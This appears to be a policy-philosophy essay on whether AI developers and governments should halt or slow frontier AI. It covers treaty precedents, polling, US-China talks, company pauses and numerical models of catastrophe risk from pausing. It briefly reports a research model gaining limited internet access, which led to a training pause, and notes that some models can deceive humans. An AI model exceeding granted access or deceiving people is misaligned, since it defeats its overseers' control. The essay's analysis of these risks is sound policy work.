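Estlund takes no side between the two views, but he agrees that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do one of them alone. It may be good to have steak and steak sauce, but the sauce is not much good without the steak. He uses this point to defend demanding theories of justice. Perhaps a society ought to both set up certain institutions and comply with them, but ought not to set them up if people will not comply. Similarly, two governments might have a duty to sign a treaty to halt and keep to it, even if it would be better not to sign one they are going to break.

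On the version of actualism that Jackson and Pargetter defend, then, Procrastinate still has a duty to accept and write the review, despite his unreliability. Other actualists are more lenient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them count as options only what the agent would do if he now wanted to, or something close to that. If no resolution Procrastinate could make today would lead him to write the review, then writing it is not an option for him in this sense.

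### A company that expects its rivals to carry on

Actualists and possibilists disagree about how to treat a person's *own* future choices. Both can accept that a company should take its rivals' behaviour as given if it cannot change it. A company that says it must build risky AI because its rivals will not stop is therefore not necessarily relying on actualism, though its reasoning is similar. It predicts that the race will continue and chooses the best remaining option.

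The dispute applies more directly to the companies as a group, if they can act as one. They could all stop, but they will not. A possibilist would say that they ought to stop. Actualists who follow Jackson and Pargetter would agree but add that, given that the companies will carry on, they ought to take precautions. Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, compares such duties to those of someone who has not saved enough money, who ought to start saving more now but also ought to have saved more from the beginning. Similarly, a company that takes precautions has met one duty, but that does not show it was entitled to carry on.

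The dispute also applies to a company's promises about itself. Suppose a company promises to join the race, build carefully, and stop at the first sign of serious danger. A possibilist cares whether it *could* do all this, while an actualist asks whether it *would*, once it had investors to satisfy and rivals close behind. If it would cut corners, then joining the race is like Procrastinate accepting the review. A company makes its own case look better than it is if it judges its rivals by what they will do but itself by what it could do.

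Celeste, a party leader in Gilabert's example, faces this problem. She could do more good than her successor but would probably become corrupt. Gilabert finds something morally troubling in her looking at herself from the outside and predicting that she will fail, as if she were a stone falling from a cliff. But she would lack self-knowledge if she ignored her weaknesses, especially since leading a party takes years and gives her many chances to go wrong. He thinks she should still feel regret or remorse if she steps down.

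*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) distinguishes coping responsibly with an expected failure from merely acquiescing in one's flaws. In its opening example, a friend who has come into a large sum of money says he will probably gamble it away, as if this were out of his hands. If he really expects that, he could ask someone else to look after the money. Similarly, a company that expects to give in to commercial pressure is acquiescing if it cites the pressure as a reason to drop its precautions. It could instead let an outside body stop its training runs, or ask for laws that bind it along with its rivals. Gilabert suggests that one reason people accept the enforcement of just laws is that it gives them an additional incentive to do what they should do anyway.

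### Leaving the field to less careful rivals

A careful company can reply that stepping aside would make everyone less safe. Amodei similarly argued that a company that held back would leave the work to its competitors. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out. If it joins, its own systems add six percentage points, but it reduces the risk from its rivals to 12%, perhaps by developing safety methods that they copy. Simply adding the two risks gives a total of 18%.

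On Lazar's test, the company inflicts six points of risk and averts eight. If the risks it inflicts count twice as much as the risks it fails to prevent, it should stay out, because the six points then count as 12, which is more than eight. It may join only if the risks it inflicts count less than one and a third times as much.

But giving extra weight to inflicted harm is most plausible when some people suffer so that others can benefit. Here the same people face both risks, and each of them is safer if the company joins, so they would have good reason to agree if we could ask them. I think this is the best justification a builder of risky AI could offer, and it does not depend on the company's profits.

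It does, however, depend on the figures. They assume that the company's arrival does not make its rivals race harder, and that it stays careful. Suppose that its own systems would add 11 points if it became careless, for a total of 23%. If q is the chance that it stays careful, joining lowers the risk only if

18q + 23(1 − q) < 20

which means that q has to be more than 0.6. A company that knew it had a one in two chance of ending up like Celeste should stay out, although it could do more good than anyone else.

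The company's rivals may make the same argument. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. Each has an interest in believing its own claim, so people outside the companies should check it.

Even if all five companies act reasonably as individuals, they may act wrongly as a group. Lazar imagines three people, each facing an attacker. Acting alone, each can stop his attacker only by killing him, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Each may be justified in killing if he reasonably believes that the others will not cooperate. But if the three are the kind of group that can act together, Lazar thinks the group has acted wrongly by killing, and that its members have a duty to coordinate. A random collection of people has a weaker duty. Rival companies are probably somewhere in between, since they compete but can negotiate,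 agree on standards and jointly ask governments to intervene.

Finally, a company's reason for staying in the race does not justify opposing a halt that would also bind its rivals. One company might build AI but offer to stop if its rivals verifiably do the same, while another builds AI and lobbies against any such agreement. Both keep their place in the race if their rivals carry on. If an agreement would make people safer, the second company exposes them to extra risk without protecting them any better from its rivals. On Lazar's test, that extra risk is unnecessary, even if the company was right not to stop alone.

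## How likely a halt or slowdown is

The 8% and 10% chances of a halt in the earlier examples were invented. A real estimate has to draw on several kinds of evidence, because a successful halt needs three things to happen:

P(halt) = P(governments try) × P(they agree | they try) × P(the halt works | they agree)

Polls and politicians' speeches are mainly evidence about the first factor, past negotiations about the second, and studies of existing treaties about the third. A forecaster needs to consider all three factors, but governments deciding whether to try can ignore the first.

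### Inside and outside views

*The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (Dror, 1969) treated political feasibility as a matter of probability and timing. It suggested estimating both by the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. This method works best when the experts have seen many similar attempts, but none of them has seen governments try to halt AI.

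Climate researchers face a similar question when they ask whether countries could cut emissions faster than any country has before. In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) define the feasible as what is "do-able under realistic assumptions". Like most of the philosophers, they distinguish this from what will probably happen.

Jewell and Cherp contrast two ways of judging feasibility, taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Taking the **inside view** means examining the particular case, listing the obstacles and working out how people could overcome them. Taking the **outside view** means ignoring most of the details and checking how similar cases turned out. Both sides of the argument about a halt mostly take the inside view. Advocates draft treaties and inspection schemes, and sceptics explain why these would fail. Jewell and Cherp warn that adding detail to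 a scenario can make people overconfident that it will happen, even though each added condition makes it less likely.

To take the outside view, they would first define the proposal exactly, including its scale and date. They would then find past cases with similar social processes, measure how those turned out, and see where the proposal falls among them. In 2019 Jewell and other colleagues used this method to assess whether the biggest coal-burning countries would phase out coal power. They looked at countries that had already pledged a phase-out, and compared their wealth, the quality of their governments and their dependence on coal.

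One could object that the future will differ from the past, for example because governments adopt stronger climate policies or clean energy gets much cheaper. Jewell and Cherp reply that new policies and falling costs also shaped past transitions, as did the vested interests that resisted them. Their reply is less convincing for AI, because there have been dozens of energy transitions but hardly any attempts to stop a technology with so many uses.

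An estimate also depends on who it is for. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, ask what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. Their later paper describes a study by Jenkins, who found that the highest carbon price Americans would tolerate was about a hundredth of the damage carbon does. Jenkins treated the resistance of businesses and consumers as fixed but left policymakers free to choose, because he was advising them. Lawford-Smith's rule that unwillingness counts as an obstacle only when it is someone else's gives the same result.

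### How often treaties achieve their aims

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the first systematic review of what treaties accomplish. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of them. They concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results of the other treaties.

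This is discouraging, but we can't use it as a success rate in the formula, because the review measured average effects in different policy areas and covered 53 of more than 250,000 treaties. It also included only treaties that states had already concluded, not negotiations that collapsed, so it bears only on the third factor.

The finding about enforcement matters more for a halt. Trade agreements probably work because each country gains from them and can retaliate against cheats. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have inspections and sanctions, so the poor record of treaties without enforcement is weaker evidence about its chances. But that record is a good reason to expect little from a halt that relied on promises.

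The Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did much better than most environmental treaties. Earth.Org's *3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail* credits it with phasing out 98% of those chemicals. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. Narrow AI might replace general AI in some uses, such as drug discovery, but probably not for a government that wants a general military advantage.

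### Technologies that states have restrained

In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the campaign group PauseAI cites the Montreal Protocol and several other agreements as evidence that a halt is possible. The table below includes most of these cases and adds a pause in genetic engineering research.

| Technology | What happened | Why AI may be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Countries almost eliminated them | Substitutes existed |
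| Biological weapons | 185 states joined a ban, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme | The weapons had little commercial value |
| Chemical weapons | 193 states joined a ban, though Syria used them after joining | Armies had other weapons that worked as well or better |
| Weather warfare | 78 states joined a ban | Nobody had an effective weapon to give up |
| Nuclear weapons | They spread to nine states, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s | The nuclear powers kept their own |
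| Human cloning | About 60 countries banned it fully or partly, and there is no verified case | It offers little profit or power |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed in 1975 under safety rules | The field was small and mostly academic |

The genetic engineering pause is the precedent closest in purpose to the proposed halt. Scientists stopped their experiments because of a danger that nobody had yet seen, and started again when they had rules for handling it. But they needed only months to write the rules, and no government thought its survival depended on the experiments.

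PauseAI's list consists of successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often such attempts succeed. The most instructive failure may be the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and then give up its own bombs. The technology was dangerous but had civilian uses, one country was ahead, and the plan depended on inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later.

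If we add the Baruch Plan to the table, seven of the eight cases led to some restraint, but hardly any involved a leading power giving up a technology that it valued highly and couldn't replace. Any estimate based on these cases therefore depends heavily on which ones we count. PauseAI replies to the lack of precedent that everything that ever happened had a first time. That is a good answer to the claim that a halt has no chance, but it doesn't help us choose between a probability of 1% and one of 20%.

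### What voters want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February survey of US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll published in October, in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The two questions differ a little, but opinion about the pace seems to have changed little in the months between them, when heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

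Support for a halt is harder to measure because it depends on the question. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

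In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them supported both. The two results may be compatible, because many voters apparently want more caution but have no firm view about which policy would provide it.

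A Fox News poll came closer to the choice that politicians describe. In that poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. So the public would probably not be hostile to a president who proposed a halt, at least at first.

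But people can prefer a policy without caring much about it. Sceptics in online debates point out that few Americans name AI when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem, and they expect voters to punish any politician who damaged the economy to stop it. Polls of Americans also don't measure what the Chinese government would accept. The polls are a reason to raise estimates of the chance that the US government tries for a halt, but not of the chance that it would succeed.

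### What the two governments are doing

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most ambitious bill so far, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

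The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little prospect of passing soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even some natural allies have held back, such as the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

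If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Even if the current bill passed, only the United States would pause unless other countries joined.

President Trump opposes slowing AI development. In a speech to the United Nations in September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Roll Call quotes him as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The same week, he hosted Xi Jinping at the White House, where the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left their competition over technology unresolved.

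The new talks between the U.S. and China are further from a halt than they sound. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both sides, promising an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese statement calls it an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the talks are not specifically about systems that outthink people.

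Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either side to slow down. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China has been warmer about the talks, at least in public, and calls them an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But a country that is behind has good reason to welcome talks even if it would not accept inspectors.

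If either government would rather race than have both pause, trust, inspections and treaty text won't help until its leaders change their minds. Trump's remarks indicate that the United States prefers to race for now. This is evidence that the two governments are unlikely to both want a pause while he is president, but it is little guide to what they could achieve if both were willing.

### What the companies have done

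AI companies have shown that they can pause some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now has a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

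These pauses are better evidence about technical control than about politics. OpenAI stopped because of a particular incident and resumed after changing its safeguards. Both pauses were so short that rivals could gain little from them, whereas a halt might last for years. Still, the pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any stop impossible.

Governments can also stop a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, as Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The episode shows that officials can act much faster than Congress. But Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. A halt that covered only one company would likewise leave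 rival systems available.

Pressure from inside the companies is growing. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Several employees of leading companies have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill.

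Staff who are hard to replace could make it difficult for a company to continue developing risky AI, especially if they acted together. So far, most of those who have protested have signed statements, and a few have resigned. A larger walkout would be much stronger evidence that a company might stop.

The heads of AI companies mostly make their support conditional, as Amodei does when he asks for a freeze that other countries can verify. They risk little by making such promises as long as nobody expects the conditions to be met. But the promises could matter a good deal if governments proposed a halt, because companies that had asked for one would find it awkward to lobby against it.

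### The case for odds near zero

Some sceptics think all this activity will come to nothing. One of their main arguments is that states negotiated nuclear treaties after Hiroshima had shown what the bombs could do, but they would have to agree on a halt *before* anyone builds a superintelligence. People can easily dismiss an abstract danger as science fiction, and the first clear demonstration of it might be a disaster from which humanity can't recover.

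Advocates answer that smaller accidents could have the same effect. PauseAI expects unemployment and incidents involving AI to win over people who would not consider a pause today, and wants proposals ready by then. The genetic engineering pause also shows that experts can act on a warning without a disaster, though they were restricting only their own work. The public is also less complacent than some sceptics assume. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. But an accident bad enough to frighten governments might come too late, or might persuade them to race harder for control of the technology.

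Another argument is that any threshold for dangerous AI will be arbitrary. Developers can game a limit on computing power or test scores, and a model might be dangerous in one respect but look harmless in others. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, lists the capacity to deceive humans as a warning sign of superintelligence. Some models already have that capacity, and Reason claimed in a headline that the bill "would criminalize today's AI".

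The limits are arbitrary, which is a good reason to draft them carefully and revise them often, but a weaker reason to think a halt impossible, since speed limits and drinking ages are arbitrary too. A crude limit can still be useful if it catches most of the dangerous projects. The limits would have to tighten as algorithms improve, but the council that Scher and colleagues propose could tighten them without a new treaty.

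Sceptics also argue that politics moves more slowly than AI. Major arms treaties took years to negotiate, while AI companies release new models every few months. Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Within nine months, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking for one, and the US and China agreed to talk about incidents. But Congress passed no law to slow AI, and neither government has proposed a limit on training. Executive orders and informal deals could be faster than treaties, though they are easier to reverse.

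Amir thinks nuclear arms control is a good template for the rules of an AI agreement but not for enforcing them, because inspectors can find a centrifuge plant more easily than an AI model. He adds that American export controls did not stop China, where the chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter restrictions. He would rather pursue rules that each country has reason to keep regardless of what its rivals do, such as human control over lethal decisions.

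PauseAI replies that governments can control the chips instead, since only ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC and Nvidia dominate the next steps in the supply chain. This answers part of Amir's objection, because a halt would restrict training and not just the use of finished models. His example also concerns controls that China was trying to evade, whereas a halt by treaty would have China's consent. PauseAI is less convincing when it suggests that a ban in the United States alone might be enough because China is "pretty far behind". Scher and colleagues put the gap at only about six months.

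Finally, AI is worth far more to its makers than most of the technologies in the table. Nobody sold nuclear weapons to the public, and states had little use for ever larger bombs once they could destroy any city. But there is no obvious point at which a company or an army would stop benefiting from more capable AI. A halt could leave existing models in use, which would reduce the loss, but investors have also paid for the next generation. AI's value seems to be the best reason to expect a halt to be harder to achieve than past agreements, and none of the historical cases that advocates cite really refutes it.

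### How far apart the estimates are

People on both sides usually give their forecasts in words rather than numbers. Amodei calls the chance that China would join a pause "very low", and Sekatskaya sees "virtually no chance" of a voluntary freeze. These forecasts are also about different events. Someone could agree with both and still give a verified treaty a 10% chance if both governments wanted one.

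The next table shows how quickly moderate differences add up. Its figures for a halt within five years are illustrative, not published forecasts.

| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments seriously try | 5% | 40% |
| They agree, if they try | 10% | 40% |
| The halt works, if they agree | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall chance** | **0.1%** | **9.6%** |
| **Chance if they try** | **2%** | **24%** |

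There is too little evidence so far to rule out either column. The two people differ at most eightfold on any one factor, but almost a hundredfold on the overall chance. Their estimates of success *if governments try* differ only twelvefold, but still fall on opposite sides of the 9.4% break-even probability in the earlier example.

A slowdown is more likely than a halt because it doesn't require agreement on a complete stop, and companies could begin one by lengthening their safety tests. OpenAI has said that its new requirements might delay releases. A slowdown that covered every leading developer would still face most of the same trust problems as a halt, and a delay of a few weeks at one company might achieve very little.

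Some new evidence should change these estimates more than other evidence. The usual way to update a probability is to convert it to odds and multiply them by a **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the evidence if a halt is coming divided by its probability if one isn't. For example, a 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97. An event that is five times as likely if a halt is coming raises the odds to 15 to 97, or about 13%. The ratios below are also rough guesses.

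| Event | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Another poll finds two-thirds support for a pause | 1.1 | 3.3% |
| An AI accident kills many people | 4 | 11% |
| The US and China exchange lists of large data centres | 5 | 13% |
| Both governments propose inspections of training | 20 | 38% |
| One government abandons the talks | 0.3 | 0.9% |

Polls have already found that most Americans want more caution, so another would do little to change the estimated chance of a halt or slowdown. An accident would be fairly weak evidence despite being dramatic, because it could lead to a race as well as a halt. The most informative evidence would be a government making a major concession, such as allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres. American officials could easily get some of that evidence by asking China to exchange data-centre locations through the new dialogue.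 A refusal would lower the estimate, but officials would at least have the Chinese government's answer instead of an American guess about it.

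## What a failed or short-lived attempt would cost

If talks about a halt broke down quietly, the loss might be a few months of diplomats' time. A country could lose much more if it closed its leading laboratories and reopened them after a careless rival had overtaken it. In the earlier example, an attempt needed a 3% chance of success to break even if failure did no harm, but 27% if failure added five percentage points of risk.

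### Keeping a fallback

Much of the work towards a halt can be done alongside AI development and safety research. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. In the same list, it asked Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

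Other attempts rule out falling back on a different approach if they fail. A company that disbands its frontier team can no longer use its lead to make models safer, and a government that relies entirely on a treaty may let its safety research lapse.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a halt, 20% if development goes ahead with a good safety programme, and 30% if it goes ahead without one. A government that gives up the safety programme to pursue a halt with a one in ten chance of success faces a risk of

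0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%

It would do better to forget the halt, unless the chance of success were above 40%. If it tries for a halt and keeps the safety programme going, the risk is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%

This beats the 20% risk of not trying, and with the fallback intact any chance of success would be enough.

Trying takes time, however, and the fallback may disappear in the meantime, perhaps because a careless rival takes the lead. On these figures, trying first is still better if the chance of losing the fallback is below one in six. The case for trying first therefore depends on that chance being low, and people who disagree about a halt often disagree about how low it is.

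### Losing the lead to someone less careful

If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, a less careful one will eventually build the most capable systems. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months, close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone.

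The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a halted leader would stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Part of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower six months behind that owes about 80% of its progress to copying would need about 12 months. One that copied nothing would need only six.

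Nobody has measured how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and infers the share from it, so the model does not independently confirm that a pause would gain a year. But the mechanism is plausible. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) makes the same point about an American slowdown, which would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to train on and worse algorithms to steal.

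Gan then estimates the effect on risk over the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own systems. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, and estimates the world's risk at 80% when the follower races too. This falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months.

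On these figures, a lone pause achieves nearly as much as a joint one, but the figures depend on a strong assumption. Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a joint 24-month pause, compared with 7% under Gan's assumption.

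Some slowdowns by one country do harm even on the favourable assumption. Gan tests a cap on the leader's monthly risk, and a rule that the leader must do its research with older models. When the leader is considered alone, the cap lowers its risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule lowers it to 68%. With a rival racing, the cap raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule raises it to 87%. Both policies slow the leader most towards the end, when models are most dangerous, and let the rival catch up then. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power throughout, and giving 25% to safety research, lowers the world's risk to 41%.

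A slowdown also uses up part of a country's lead. In the model, even if the country stays in front, it has less time for a later pause. If it used better security to halve the rate of copying before it paused, it could pause for about three months longer, and the risk would fall to 18% instead of 29%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a pause by a front-runner relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the front-runner must notice this in time and be willing to resume.

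### Computing power that piles up

Chip factories may keep producing chips during a pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that stops for a year has four times as much when it resumes work. If it uses it all at once, capabilities could jump faster than they would have without the pause, and researchers would have less time to study each new model. People in AI policy call this an **overhang**.

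Finke points out that if an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect governments not to renew it could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development. Cheating also becomes faster as computing power grows during the pause. In the model of agreements, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, but one that resumed two years in would need less than six months.

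A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers a 12-month pause in which researchers learn nothing. The pause adds danger because people keep using the existing model. Afterward, though, the laboratory has more computing power, so it spends less time in each of the later, more dangerous stages. Even so, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if it comes at the start of the period, but raises it if it starts after month 13.

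This result assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model does not depend on how quickly the laboratory gets there. People who worry about an overhang usually reject this assumption. Gan accepts that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rose more than in proportion to speed.

A better reply to the worry is that nobody has to use all the computing power at once. A laboratory that restarts a year late could keep to its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give some of the rest to safety research. Governments could require a gradual increase by raising the limits on training in steps, as Finke suggests.

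But that requires an orderly ending. If a halt collapses because one government withdraws, nobody may be left to enforce the steps. Finke recommends that governments give four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build. The other governments would then have some time to prepare before the race resumed.

### Spending political support

Bostrom lists several ways a push for a pause could backfire, even if it fails. If nobody heeds the warning and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave it lose credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. AI companies might unite against safety researchers, and governments might conclude from calls for a ban that the technology is important enough to get before anyone else does.

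Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, and there is one piece of evidence against the first. AI companies carried on after the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of several of them were asking for a slowdown. The failed call did not prevent support from growing, though perhaps it grew only because the models became more alarming.

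Other failures could do more harm than an ignored letter. If two governments signed a treaty and then accused each other of cheating, they might trust each other less than if they had never negotiated. This is a reason to start with smaller commitments that would do less damage if they collapsed, such as exchanging lists of data centres.

### Rules that bind only those who comply

A restriction may stop law-abiding developers while others carry on in secret or abroad. Winter and Bullock warn that overly strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Bostrom says a pause that exempts national security could move the work into military laboratories, where outsiders would know less about it. Governments can also break a ban they have signed, as the Soviet Union did on a large scale with its secret biological weapons programme.

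Frontier AI is harder to hide than germs, because training currently takes thousands of chips. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret project would risk being noticed. However, the researchers might move to a country that inspectors cannot enter.

The harm from a failed halt also depends on what would have happened without it. A country that ignores a halt would probably have raced anyway. The failed halt makes things worse only if the developers who complied would otherwise have used their position to do something useful, such as develop safety methods that others copied, or if their absence makes the others bolder.

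Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt might become permanent, or that enforcing it might lead to a more totalitarian world. These are serious objections to a halt, but they are risks of a successful halt rather than of a failed attempt.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Safety research done during a pause stays useful even if the pause collapses. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. An agreement that lasted only six months would therefore remove about 40% of that danger, not counting any harm its collapse caused.

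Researchers have to use the time, though. Under the simplest option in the AI Futures Project's plan, companies would spend all their computing power on serving customers, and Gan assumes that safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual speed. Companies could be required to do safety research, but regulators can't easily tell it from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish the results, so that any company advancing capabilities in the name of safety would be helping its competitors. Publishing would also help because rivals that never paused could use the safety methods.

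Verification tools can also outlast the attempt that produced them. Barnett notes that governments need largely the same equipment and inspectors to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. Money spent preparing to verify a halt could therefore make a slowdown possible even if the halt never happens.

A failed attempt could shift public opinion in either direction. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed call for a pause might lead to more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative, and might make governments prepare more seriously for advanced AI. There is as little evidence for this as there is that failure would discredit the campaigners.

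### When a month's pause lowers the risk

How much a short pause achieves depends on when it happens. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan imagines a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. It faces two kinds of danger. **State hazard** is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up with every month. **Step hazard** is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

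monthly danger = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

If the monthly dangers add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

During a pause there is no step hazard, but the current model remains in use. If the laboratory afterwards continues at the pace it would have kept anyway, an extra month lowers the total risk when

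m × A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained during a one-month pause, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start of the 18 months, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so the pause is well worth taking. Later, A falls, and w rises because the model in use is more dangerous. From month 15.9 on, a pause adds more risk than it removes.

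A laboratory can do better by moving its computing power from capability research to safety research, which makes it learn about twice as fast. Gan finds that a 12-month pause of this kind leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if it begins at once. The rest of this table comes from applying the same equations to later start dates.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
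| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 81% |

Month 0 is the month in which AI can fully automate software engineering, so the table doesn't directly cover a pause before then.

The model is not evidence that pauses work, because Gan assumes much of that at the outset. The value of m comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a year's pause. The model is more informative about how fast safety must improve for a pause to be worthwhile. An extra month at the start is worthwhile if research removes more than about 0.2% of later danger. That threshold rises to about 1.4% at month 12 and about 5% at month 15. Someone sceptical about safety research could therefore still accept an early pause, though not a late one.

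The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan tests this by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Starting the slowdown at once is still best, unless half of what researchers learn early on also becomes useless for later models. In that case, it is best to start in month 9, which leaves a 27% risk compared with 30% for starting at once. Waiting therefore helps only a little even when conditions favour it, and the table shows how much a laboratory could lose by waiting too long.

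### Deaths while the world waits

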